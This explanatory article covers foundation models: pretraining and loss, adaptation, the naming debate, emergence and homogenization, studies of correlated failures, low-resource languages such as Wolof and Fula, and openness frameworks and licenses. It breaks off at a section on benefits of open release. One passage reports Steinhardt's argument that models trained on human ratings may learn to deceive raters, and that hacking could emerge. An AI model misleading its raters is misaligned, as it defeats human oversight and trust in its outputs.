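# Foundation models and the case for releasing them openly for languages other than English

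## What a foundation model is

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model trained once on a very broad body of data, which its developers or others can then adapt to many tasks. The best-known chatbots run on foundation models, as do many translation, transcription and search systems. Training one from scratch takes a great deal of data, computing power and money, while adapting an existing one takes much less of all three. This difference matters a lot for languages other than English, because most of the world's more than 6,000 languages don't have enough text to train a large model. A university group or small company working on one of those languages may still be able to adapt someone else's model, if the owner lets them have a copy.

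*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a book-length survey by more than a hundred people at Stanford University, coined the term "foundation model". It defined one as a model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks, meaning the particular jobs that users want done. The definition sets no minimum size and does not mention text. It also sets no threshold for "broad", so some cases are borderline.

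Their three examples were BERT, a text model from Google; GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI; and CLIP, also from OpenAI, which learned to match pictures with captions from 400 million images found on the internet. All three are now outdated, but they are still useful for explaining the ideas because they are simple and researchers have studied them thoroughly.

### Weights and pretraining

A trained model consists of a fixed procedure for computation and a very long list of numbers used in it. These numbers are called parameters or weights, and training sets their values. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and train it further, so the debate over open release is largely about whether to publish that file.

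GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor GPT-2, and takes up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Kimi K3, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI put online on July 27, 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, sixteen times as many as GPT-3 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, also lists 104 billion "activated" parameters. Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts, meaning that the network contains many parallel blocks and routes each piece of text through only a few of them. A single step therefore uses fewer parameters than a step of GPT-3 did, but running the model still requires storing all 2.8 trillion.

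Pretraining, the first of the two stages in the Stanford definition, uses self-supervised learning, in which the training targets come from the data itself. Older image models learned from examples that people had labeled by hand, such as the ImageNet-1K collection of about a million pictures in 1,000 categories. Labeling costs money, which limits the amount of data available. BERT's developers hid words in ordinary sentences and trained the model to fill them in, so that from "I like ___ sprouts" it had to recover the missing word. GPT-3's developers trained it to predict the next word from the words before. Course slides from Vassar College (2025) explain that next-word training is self-supervised because the right answer is whichever word occurs next in the text, so nobody has to label anything.

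Before a model reads text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into units called tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer word breaks into several.

At each position a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The next-token loss measures how badly those probabilities did. Take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take its logarithm, flip the sign, and average over all N positions:

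loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

Suppose a model has read "I" and then goes on through the sentence "I like Brussels sprouts." The probabilities here are made up:

| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | −ln p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| like | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Brussels | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| sprouts | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The last column adds up to 6.91, so the loss is 6.91 / 4 = 1.73. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 5.6, which means the model's uncertainty was roughly that of an even choice among 5.6 tokens at each step. Two thirds of the loss comes from "Brussels". If further training raised that one probability from 0.01 to 0.16, the loss would fall to 1.03 and the perplexity to 2.8. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a perplexity of exactly 50,000, and an untrained model starts near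 that value. Pretraining repeats this calculation over an enormous amount of text, adjusting the weights slightly each time to lower the loss. The standard textbook on the subject is Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026).

Perplexity is a fair way to compare models only if they share a tokenizer, because it is an average over tokens, and different tokenizers can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. The comparison is easy to get wrong for languages that a tokenizer splits into many short pieces.

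Training a model to predict the next word can make it useful because reaching a low loss on broad text takes more than learning to spell. To give "Dakar" a high probability after "The capital of Senegal is", the model needs something like factual knowledge, and to get a verb ending right, it needs something like grammar.

Models trained on the two guessing games have different designs. BERT is an encoder. It reads a whole passage at once, using the words on both sides of each position, and turns the passage into numbers, which suits sorting and labeling text. GPT-3 is a decoder. It uses only the preceding text and adds one token at a time, so it can write. An encoder–decoder has one half that reads the input and another that writes the output, which suits translation. T5 and BART, from the same era as BERT, have this design.

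### Adaptation

Pretraining produces a base model, which reliably does little more than continue text. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, since both occur in documents. Adaptation, the second stage, makes the model useful for particular tasks.

Fine-tuning changes a pretrained model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, or instructions paired with good replies. Starting from a pretrained model quickly brought large improvements. On New York's Regents science exam for eighth-graders, the best system in 2018 scored 73.1%; a year later, an adapted foundation model scored 91.6%. Bommasani and colleagues report the same pattern for the vast majority of the field's standard language tasks. The method is also used for speech. The developers of wav2vec 2.0, a speech model, pretrained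 it on audio alone and then adapted it using audio with transcripts.

In-context learning does not change the model's weights. The user writes a prompt that describes the task, perhaps with a few solved examples, and the model continues the pattern. If the prompt gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the most likely continuation is the fourth word's translation. GPT-3 did a passable job on many tasks this way, although its developers had neither trained it for them nor expected the ability to appear. The Stanford group calls such unplanned behavior emergence. However, Schneider (2022), in *Foundation models in brief*, noted that GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers from a prompt, but that its accuracy dropped below 80% at three digits.

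### Why "foundation"

Bommasani and Liang (2021) recount in *Reflections on Foundation Models* that the group chose the name after several weeks of debate and a tournament between candidates, including "inframodel", "pluripotent model" and "base model". "Foundation" won because a foundation is unfinished until somebody builds on it, and because a great deal may come to rest on it, so it matters whether it is built well.

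None of the existing terms fit well. "Language model" was too narrow, because CLIP handles pictures and other models of the same kind handle speech or proteins. "Pretrained model" suggested that everything noteworthy happens after pretraining, and it didn't convey to people outside machine learning that the field's practice had changed. "General-purpose model" conveyed that the models have many uses but not that they are unfinished.

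Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021) reported complaints that the name "foundation model" gave large language models a clean slate, or more credit than they deserved. Bommasani and Liang replied that the word makes the existing criticisms more serious, because flaws in a foundation affect whatever is built on it. They also pointed out that they had avoided "foundational", which would have implied that the models contain the basic principles of AI. The 2021 survey supports them, stating that nobody could yet tell whether the foundation was trustworthy. Still, the critics had a point, because more people hear a name than the caveats that come with it.

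### From data creation to deployment

A foundation model is only one part of what reaches the public. Bommasani and colleagues divide the process of building and releasing one into five stages: data creation, data curation, training, adaptation and deployment.

A small project from Senegal illustrates the early stages, although it did not use a foundation model. In *SENCORPUS*, Nguer, Lo and colleagues (2020) wanted to build a system to translate French into Wolof, one of the country's main languages. People had created much of the data long before, when they translated the Bible and the Quran, compiled dictionaries and wrote down short stories. Few of them were probably thinking about machine learning. The Stanford group makes the general point that all data has an owner and that somebody made it for a purpose, which may have had nothing to do with training a model.

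The project team curated the data themselves. They converted PDFs and web pages into plain text, proofread the results, and matched each French sentence with its Wolof counterpart, partly by software and partly by hand. Native speakers translated more sentences where no Wolof version existed. The team produced about 70,000 sentence pairs, half of them religious. Someone who downloads a large part of the web has to make similar choices about what to keep.

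Next comes training, which gets most of the attention in AI research. Nguer and colleagues trained their translation models from scratch on this one corpus. With a foundation model, most of the training happens elsewhere on far more data, and a corpus like theirs is used later to adapt the model. For a real product, adaptation also includes what developers add around the model, such as rules that restrict its output, a classifier that catches toxic text, and a check of its answers against documents. Finally, developers deploy the system, often to a small fraction of users first.

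A different organization can handle each stage. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights after training, and people it has never met can adapt the model. Dividing the work into stages also helps with questions that are hard to answer about a model in general, such as whether it is ethical. One can ask whether the data were taken without consent when examining creation and curation, and whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice when examining adaptation and deployment.

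Training and adaptation overlap more than the list suggests. OpenAI made Codex, its early programming model, by continuing to train GPT-3, and the Stanford group counts Codex as a foundation model in its own right. Similarly, when a second developer resumes pretraining a published base model on a large amount of text in a new language, the work is adaptation from the first developer's perspective but training from the second's.

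### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little usable digital text, speech or annotation, however many people speak it. Scanned grammar books, for example, are of little use for training a model, which requires machine-readable sentences.

Researchers do not use the term "low-resource" consistently. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a close reading of 150 papers, found definitions based on four kinds of criteria: money and politics; the supply of speakers, experts and devices; data and software; and how much say the community has over the technology. Lack of data was the most common criterion. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) counted 1,073 languages that papers had described as low-resource or something similar, with from a few hundred to over a billion speakers each.

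Massoud and Ahmadi then tried to replace the label with a number. They scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 by their presence in text corpora, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and collections of translated sentences. Of these, 73.6% scored below 10. Only 210 languages appeared in any of the nine benchmarks, so nobody can use those benchmarks to test models that supposedly cover the others. Speaker numbers explain only part of the differences in score. Basque and Welsh score high for their size because institutions and volunteers have put work into them. The index credits a language for appearing in a corpus regardless of the quality of the text, which inflates the scores of small languages, but it also leaves out resources that target a single language family, which lowers them.

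In the 2021 survey, Bommasani and colleagues use Fula, a West African language, as an example of a language with many speakers (over 65 million, they write) and few if any resources for language processing. They cite Nguer and colleagues, whose paper gives no such number. Inalco, the French institute for the study of languages and civilizations, puts the figure at over 20 million and warns that any total is hard to establish because the language is spread across some twenty countries. Indiana University gives approximately 35 million. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *About Fulfulde* does give 65 million, and adds that people outside the Fula ethnic group often speak it as a second language. So 65 million is probably best read as a high estimate that includes second-language speakers, and "tens of millions" is safer.

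The claim about resources was sound when the survey came out. Nguer and colleagues had found collections of translated sentences for Wolof and Fula "virtually nonexistent", and they had little Fula material themselves, though they planned to include the language. Resources have since improved somewhat, at least for speech. WAXAL, an open collection of African-language recordings, now includes Fula (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026).

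## Emergence, homogenization and the risks the 2021 report drew from them

A team that adapts someone else's model to Wolof or Fula may inherit that model's flaws, and so may every other team that starts from it. This dependence is central to the 2021 report by Bommasani and colleagues. They summarized the significance of foundation models in two words, emergence and homogenization, and many of the risks they describe come from the combination.

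### How the two trends developed

The 2021 report uses "emergence" to mean that a system's behavior arises from training without anyone explicitly constructing it. It uses "homogenization" to mean that many applications come to rely on the same methods, and eventually on the same few models. It describes both trends as starting well before foundation models.

Machine learning spread through AI research in the 1990s. Programmers began supplying examples of a task, and a learning algorithm derived the procedure from them, so programmers no longer had to write it out themselves. One generic algorithm, such as logistic regression, could handle many tasks, so the field's algorithms homogenized. But for hard tasks like recognizing objects in photographs, experts still had to write formulas that turned raw pixels into more useful measurements, called features.

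Deep learning took over much of that work from about 2010. Developers trained large neural networks directly on the pixels, and the features emerged during training. They could also use the same network design, or architecture, for many applications, so architectures homogenized. Two companies might choose the same architecture, but each still trained its own copy on its own data.

With foundation models, the companies also share the trained model. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2021 that almost all the best language-processing systems were adapted from a few models, such as BERT, BART and T5. Self-supervised language modeling was a specialty within the field until about 2019, when it became the basis for most of the field's work. More of the models' abilities also emerged from training without being explicitly designed, such as GPT-3's in-context learning.

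An improvement to a shared model can therefore reach every application built on it, and so can a flaw. Sharing is most attractive where data for a task are scarce, which is why the Stanford group had high hopes for medicine and law. The same reasoning applies to languages with little text. Those languages also appear in few benchmarks, so people are less likely to notice a flaw that affects them. Emergence makes the problem worse, because a behavior that nobody specified is hard to test for. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that aggressive homogenization through such models is "risky business".

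### Incentives and access

Drug companies have little incentive to develop malaria treatments because the people who need them can't pay, and Bommasani and colleagues expect technology companies to neglect poor and marginalized people for the same reason. The argument also applies to languages. A company deciding whether to support Fula will consider how many likely customers speak it, however many speakers it has. Bommasani and colleagues add that no single company has much reason to create an open, decentralized ecosystem for building foundation models.

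The malaria comparison is limited because a new drug is expensive to develop even when many others exist, while adapting an existing model to another language is fairly cheap. Underinvestment is therefore a bigger obstacle to training base models and collecting data than to adaptation, as long as someone has published a suitable base model.

Universities have a mission to produce public goods, so the Stanford group looked to them to fill the gap, but they were losing access to the models. Deep learning had made the field more open, since researchers had got used to publishing their code and datasets. OpenAI then offered GPT-3 only as an online service to a limited group, and it never released the training data for GPT-2. Google published BERT, but very few academics could afford to train a model like it. They could study smaller models instead, which is useful if larger models do the same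 things more accurately, but not for in-context learning, which researchers had only seen in models above a certain size. Academics could also search a published model for biases, although this might not teach them how to build a model without those biases.

As remedies, the group suggested publicly funded computing, on the scale of the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, and networks of volunteers' computers. They expected the gap between private and open models to stay large and perhaps grow, and even startups to struggle to compete. The forecast about startups looks too pessimistic now that Moonshot AI has built and published a model as large as Kimi K3. The forecast about training costs has held up better, since universities are still far from able to train a model of that size.

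### The name and the definition

Some of the sharpest criticism concerned the word "foundation". At Stanford's 2021 workshop on foundation models, the Berkeley computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik called the models "castles in the air" with "no foundations whatsoever". *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (Marcus and Davis, 2021) quotes the remark. *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (Willig, Zečević and colleagues, 2022) credits it to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, but Malik later explained the phrase as his own.

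In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, Malik (2021) wrote that he liked the method itself. His own group had pretrained an image model and fine-tuned it to detect objects in 2014. He objected to treating language models as a template for all of AI research, because he thinks intelligence develops through perceiving and acting in a physical world. He also conceded that the Stanford group might not have meant to claim so much. They mostly used "foundation" to mean something that applications are built on, which doesn't require a theory of intelligence, so the two sides were partly arguing about different claims.

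Pearl asked on Twitter by what scientific principle these models could get around the theoretical limits of methods based on data alone. One such limit is that observations can show that two things go together without settling which causes which. Willig and colleagues suggested that models might get around this because text contains statements about causes, such as that altitude lowers temperature. A model can learn such a statement without working out the cause from measurements. In their tests, GPT-3 correctly answered 11 of 15 abstract questions about causes and 21 of 36 questions about everyday physics. It also answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, but got the answer right when they reworded the question. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the distinction between learning statements about causes and working causes out from data still partly answers Pearl's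 question. A model can repeat causal knowledge that people have written down, but this doesn't show that it could discover a new cause from data.

Marcus and Davis were mainly concerned about reliability. A programmer who writes a word processor can count on the operating system to store a file practically every time, and they saw nothing comparable in foundation models. One of their examples came from the linguist Allyson Ettinger, who found that BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird". Current models can handle examples like this, as well as the arithmetic that Marcus and Davis criticized earlier models for getting wrong, but nobody can yet rely on them as they would on a file system. Marcus and Davis also shared the linguist Emily Bender's worry that exaggerated claims for foundation models would deprive other kinds of research of resources.

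The Stanford definition posed a separate problem for lawmakers, because a rule needs a boundary and the definition has no sharp one. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) built on it in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defining "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. They conceded that this was still too imprecise for regulation and suggested starting with the amount of computing power used in training.

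The European Union's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" instead, and defines it mainly by a model's ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 kept the Stanford term but narrowed it to "dual-use foundation models", which had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and pose a serious risk to matters such as national security or public health. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

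### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Other critics accepted the framework but thought the Stanford group should have taken it further. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, Steinhardt agreed that emergence and homogenization were the two most important themes. But he defined emergence differently, as a change in kind caused by a change in amount, such as ice melting when the temperature rises. GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic, for example, had appeared over a thirtyfold increase in model size. He argued that if new abilities keep appearing this way, people should expect unwelcome ones too, including hacking and deception. He thought deception would become more likely as developers trained models on human ratings, because a model can raise its rating by misleading the rater.

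Steinhardt argued that homogenization is dangerous mainly because it slows the response. Replacing the enormous datasets behind current models is hard, and developers had not removed even well-known stereotypes. He estimated that a new ability takes between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often need years or decades to react.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave emergence a testable definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Bommasani and Percy Liang, who led the Stanford survey, were among the co-authors.

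Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo soon objected that the jumps might be a mirage produced by the choice of metric, an argument that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes. Many tests use exact match, which gives no credit for an answer that is almost right. Suppose that a sum has a five-digit answer, and that a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily as the model grows:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
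| --- | --- |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

These numbers are only an illustration and treat the digits as independent. A plot of the right-hand column stays almost flat and then climbs steeply, although the model improves throughout. Schaeffer and his co-authors showed that several reported jumps became smooth curves under a metric that gives partial credit.

Du and colleagues replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that some of the smooth metrics measure the wrong thing. One of these was the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On a quiz with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always gives them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% averages 0.80, and one that always gives each of them 25% averages 0.75. The second model scores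 better, although neither model's answers depend on the question. Du and colleagues trained models of several sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, and found that some abilities appeared only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even on continuous metrics. They therefore proposed defining emergence by a model's loss instead of its size.

So some of the jumps came from the scoring, and others may be real. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail metric but climbs smoothly on a finer one. For a user who needs the whole sum to be right, pass-or-fail is the metric that matters.

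The dispute weakens the 2021 argument less than one might expect. Bommasani and colleagues defined emergence as behavior that nobody explicitly constructed, and such behavior can develop gradually. A smooth metric helps with forecasting only if someone already knows which ability to measure, and nobody was tracking in-context learning before GPT-3 had it. Steinhardt's comparison of speeds doesn't depend on sudden jumps either, since institutions can be too slow to respond to a change that takes three years.

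### Whether systems built on the same parts fail together

Homogenization can mean that developers use the same models or that people end up with the same results. Blodgett and Madaio, in *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education*, were concerned with results. The Stanford survey had proposed using foundation models to bring good education to all learners. Blodgett and Madaio replied that free online university courses had come with the same promise, but that most people who completed them were already well educated and from richer countries. They expected a few shared models to spread one style of teaching and one variety of language. They noted, for instance, that the filter used to clean C4, a large collection of English web text, removed a disproportionate share of documents in African American English. They also expected teachers to have little say in a model that was finished before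 it reached them.

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, concluded more generally that people affected by a model can't meaningfully shape it if it is supposed to serve everyone. They called this limit the "participatory ceiling." They reviewed the ways AI companies had collected public input, such as paying people to rank a model's answers or having about 1,000 Americans vote on principles for a chatbot. None of these let participants decide whether to build the model or what to train it on. They recommended giving communities control over a middle layer of shared tools and rules for one field, such as journalism or clinical care. A language community could presumably use a similar layer.

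Researchers have since tried to test these predictions by measuring whether systems with shared parts fail the same people. Before that work, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, their decisions as a whole can get worse, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each would have used alone. When employers judge applicants separately, one may hire a good applicant whom another has wrongly turned down, and a shared algorithm removes that second chance.

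Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced a measure of the overlap. It is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the failures were independent. If two systems each fail 10% of people and their failures are independent, both would fail the same 1% of people. If the actual share is 4%, the ratio is 4.

They first varied the training data, using German credit records and US census data. Some groups of models learned from the same records, and others from different records from the same source. Models with the same records generally failed the same individuals more often, but their error rates were nearly identical, so comparing accuracy would have missed the effect. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups.

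Sharing a foundation model had less consistent effects. The team trained systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Contrary to the team's prediction, the failures of systems built on CLIP overlapped less than those of systems trained from scratch. Among the systems built on CLIP, failures overlapped less with full fine-tuning than when the team left CLIP unchanged and added only a small classifier. Four text-classification tasks with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, gave the same ordering. This is some evidence against the claim that every adapted model inherits the flaws of its base, and it suggests that the amount and method of adaptation matter.

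Commercial systems often failed on the same inputs. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used an audit, from 2020 to 2022, of nine systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, with three systems for each of three tasks. On one set of spoken commands, the three systems failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings. All three failed on 12.9% of them, compared with about 2.7% if their failures had been independent. Improvements did little for the inputs that all three systems got wrong. These inputs accounted for 27% of the errors that a system could have fixed from one year to the next, but only 10% of the errors it did fix.

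That study can't show that shared parts caused the overlap, because the team did not know what the separate vendors' products had in common. Some inputs may also be hard, although the team had no trouble labeling the examples themselves. On skin-disease images, the dermatologists' successes and failures coincided even more than the models' did, but only the models' coincided more on darker skin than on lighter skin.

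Large language models also tend to give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford benchmark collection. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and, more worryingly, for more accurate models, even from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of the answers had probably leaked into the training data, which makes those figures harder to interpret.

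Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank résumés and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, around 20% of applicants got no interview, although some of them may have been a poor fit for the job. If the firms had chosen interviewees independently at random, about 0.3% would have got none. In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person and applicants could choose among offers. Applicants who found a job did best, on average, when all the firms used the same model, because the favored ones could choose the job they liked most from several offers. Firms did worst in that case, because the strongest applicants were less likely to be hired.

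Two of the researchers behind these results have since questioned how to measure such agreement. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out that independent models will agree more than their accuracy predicts if some questions are harder than others. Suppose that half of a test is easy and half is hard, and that two unrelated models each get 95% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones right. Both have an overall accuracy of 60%, so one would expect them to be right or wrong together on 52% of the questions, but the actual figure is about 77%. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty in the HELM data, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some turned slightly negative.

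This does not prove that the models are independent, because a test can only measure a question's difficulty by which models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked unrelated because the method attributed their shared mistakes to hard questions. The agreement reappeared when the researchers added models from other companies. In a more varied set of 451 mostly open models, those that made similar mistakes tended to share a developer or model family, and the researchers concluded that some of that overlap is real.

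The largest study of real decisions, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a classifier trained for the position either recommended them or did not. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. With an average rejection rate of 41.8%, independent decisions would have produced about 3%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected every time, also more than chance predicts. For comparison, the study examined an experiment in which researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and found no more overlap in rejections than chance predicts.

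The comparison probably makes the shared vendor look worse than it is. The earlier experiment used fictitious applicants designed to be about equally appealing, but real applicants differ in ability, and separate employers would also tend to reject the weaker ones. The vendor's classifiers were not foundation models, and only 42 of them served more than one company. Most of the overlap must therefore have come from applying different classifiers to the same data, since pymetrics kept each applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days. This fits the 2022 experiments, in which shared data produced overlapping failures more reliably than a shared model did.

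## What open release hands over and what it makes possible

The parts of a model that its owner publishes and the terms of its license determine what outsiders can do with it. People use "open" for many different combinations of the two. In the experiments with CLIP, systems' failures overlapped least when developers retrained the whole model, which requires access to its weights.

### The parts of a model

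*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) divides a model into datasets, code and weights, each with its own subparts. The weights, for example, can include the base model, versions adapted to particular tasks, and checkpoints, which are copies that developers save during training. Each part can have its own license. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a classification led by the Linux Foundation, divides a release further, into 17 components. It groups them into three classes, from Class III, the minimum, to Class I, which includes everything in the other two.

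| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can do with it | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final weights and network design | Run the model, fine-tune it, continue its pretraining | III |
| Model card, data card, technical report, test results | Learn about intended uses, known weaknesses and the general makeup of the data | III |
| Training code and code for running the model | Repeat the procedure on other data, find bugs | II |
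| Test code and test data | Check the developer's scores | II |
| Training data and the code that prepared them | Look for the source of a bias, see whether test questions leaked into training, train the model again | I |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Study when and how abilities developed | I |

A model card is a short document about a model's uses, test results and risks, and a data card does the same for a dataset.

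Of everything in an open release, the weights save outsiders the most money. BigScience (2022), an international research collaboration, trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer. BigScience estimated the cost at $2 million to $5 million in cloud computing. A group with the code and data but no weights would have to spend about as much to train a similar model.

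Documentation of the training data is useful even to people who will never train a model from scratch. For example, it shows a team like the one in Senegal that BLOOM may be a poor starting point for Wolof, even though Wolof is one of its 46 languages. BigScience published each language's share of the training text, and Wolof's was 0.0004%, compared with 0.7% for Hindi. Wolof's share of the 1.6 terabytes comes to about six megabytes, not much more text than the Bible.

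Checkpoints show how a model changes during training. OpenEuroLLM, a group of European universities, research institutes and companies, saves one about every 20 billion tokens while training its Prelude 9B model. Each published checkpoint comes with the model's completions of four simple sentences in 36 languages, so an outsider can see roughly when the model began to write sensible Estonian, for example.

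### Open-weight and fully open models

A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever else the developer withholds. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) put Meta's Llama, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi in this group. Among the models released with their data and code as well, he named Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the research institute Ai2. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of their training data.

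The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the list of approved open-source software licenses, has tried to define "open source" for AI. Under its definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must therefore provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

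People disagreed about whether to require the data themselves. In its FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative explains that developers must share data when they legally can but need only describe the rest. Otherwise, it argues, nobody could make an open-source model from medical records, and open-source AI would shrink to a niche. Critics objected that a model is reproducible and transparent only with full access to its data. Both positions seem reasonable, but they serve different users. Someone adapting a model can manage with a good description of the data, whereas someone tracing a particular error may need the actual documents.

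Volunteers checked several models against the definition. Pythia, OLMo and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2 and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, did not, because they lacked required parts, had incompatible license terms, or both. BLOOM would probably have passed with a different license.

The Model Openness Framework is stricter about data, because Class I requires developers to release the datasets. It also excludes any release whose license restricts use, so BLOOM does not qualify for any class, even though BigScience published far more than most developers do.

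Few prominent models meet either standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it had little reason to exaggerate the shortfall. Some developers still release fully open models. Mozilla's example is a Swiss public consortium that released a national model's weights, data and training code.

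### Licenses

**Permissive licenses** such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone use, change and redistribute the material, including in products they sell, as long as they keep the copyright notice and license text. *DONDO* (Azunre, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) releases 26 speech-recognition models for African languages under Apache 2.0 so that others can adapt them freely, including for commercial use.

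These licenses were written for software, and weights are arguably data. According to the Model Openness Framework, most permissive licenses don't clearly cover weights, so a developer might be able to demand royalties after many people have adopted its model. The framework recommends licenses written for open data instead. The legal question was still untested in 2024, and the Open Source Initiative takes no position on whether anyone can hold copyright in weights.

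**Non-commercial licenses** let people copy and change a model but not use it commercially. The page for Meta's *nllb-200-3.3B*, a translation model covering nearly 200 languages, lists a non-commercial Creative Commons license. A university in Dakar could fine-tune the model for research, but a company there would need Meta's permission to sell a translation app that runs on it.

**Use-restricted licenses** allow redistribution but prohibit particular uses. BigScience released the resources used to develop BLOOM under Apache 2.0, but wrote the Responsible AI License (RAIL) for the model itself. The license prohibits, for example, passing off BLOOM's output as human-written. Many people asked whether BLOOM was open and whether they could share modified versions. The license did allow this, and BigScience put "open" in the name of its next license to make that clearer. The Open Source Initiative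 would still not call such a model open source, because its definition allows no restrictions on what a model is used for.

**Company licenses** contain whatever terms the developer chooses, so users have to read each license. The best-known example is Meta's license for Llama 2, which the Model Openness Framework does not classify as open source because it restricts use.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out that restrictions are hard to enforce once the weights are public, and that malicious users can easily ignore them. Restrictive terms therefore mostly affect those who intend to obey the law, such as universities and startups.

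### How open models differ from closed ones

Kapoor and 24 colleagues counted any model with widely available weights as open, even if its license restricts use, and identified five ways such models differ from closed ones. Some of the researchers came from organizations that publish open models, such as Meta and EleutherAI.

The most obvious effect of open release is broader access. Developers sometimes try to limit who gets the weights, but this rarely works. Meta intended its first LLaMA model for approved researchers, but the weights were circulating on file-sharing networks by March 2023. People who have a model's weights may still be unable to run it. BLOOM's weights take up 329 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory.

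Open models are also easier to customize. With the weights, a developer can fine-tune a model, continue its pretraining, remove parts of it, or store each weight less precisely so the model fits on cheaper hardware. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5, but customers can make only the changes the company supports.

People can run open models on their own computers, so a hospital doesn't have to send patient records to another company. Local use also helps where internet access is poor. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone.

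Developers cannot recall a model after releasing it openly. They can stop distributing it, but existing copies keep working and people can pass them on. Releasing a model is therefore a more serious decision than keeping it closed, which a company can reverse later. A team that has spent two years adapting an open model to its language can also keep using it if the supplier withdraws it.

Developers of open models can't normally see how people use them. A hosting company that runs a model for customers could do some monitoring, but nobody can monitor its use on a private computer. Critics worry about misuse largely because developers can't recall the models or monitor their use.

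### The claimed benefits and their limits

Kapoor and colleagues argue that these properties lead to several benefits, and they note limits to most of them.

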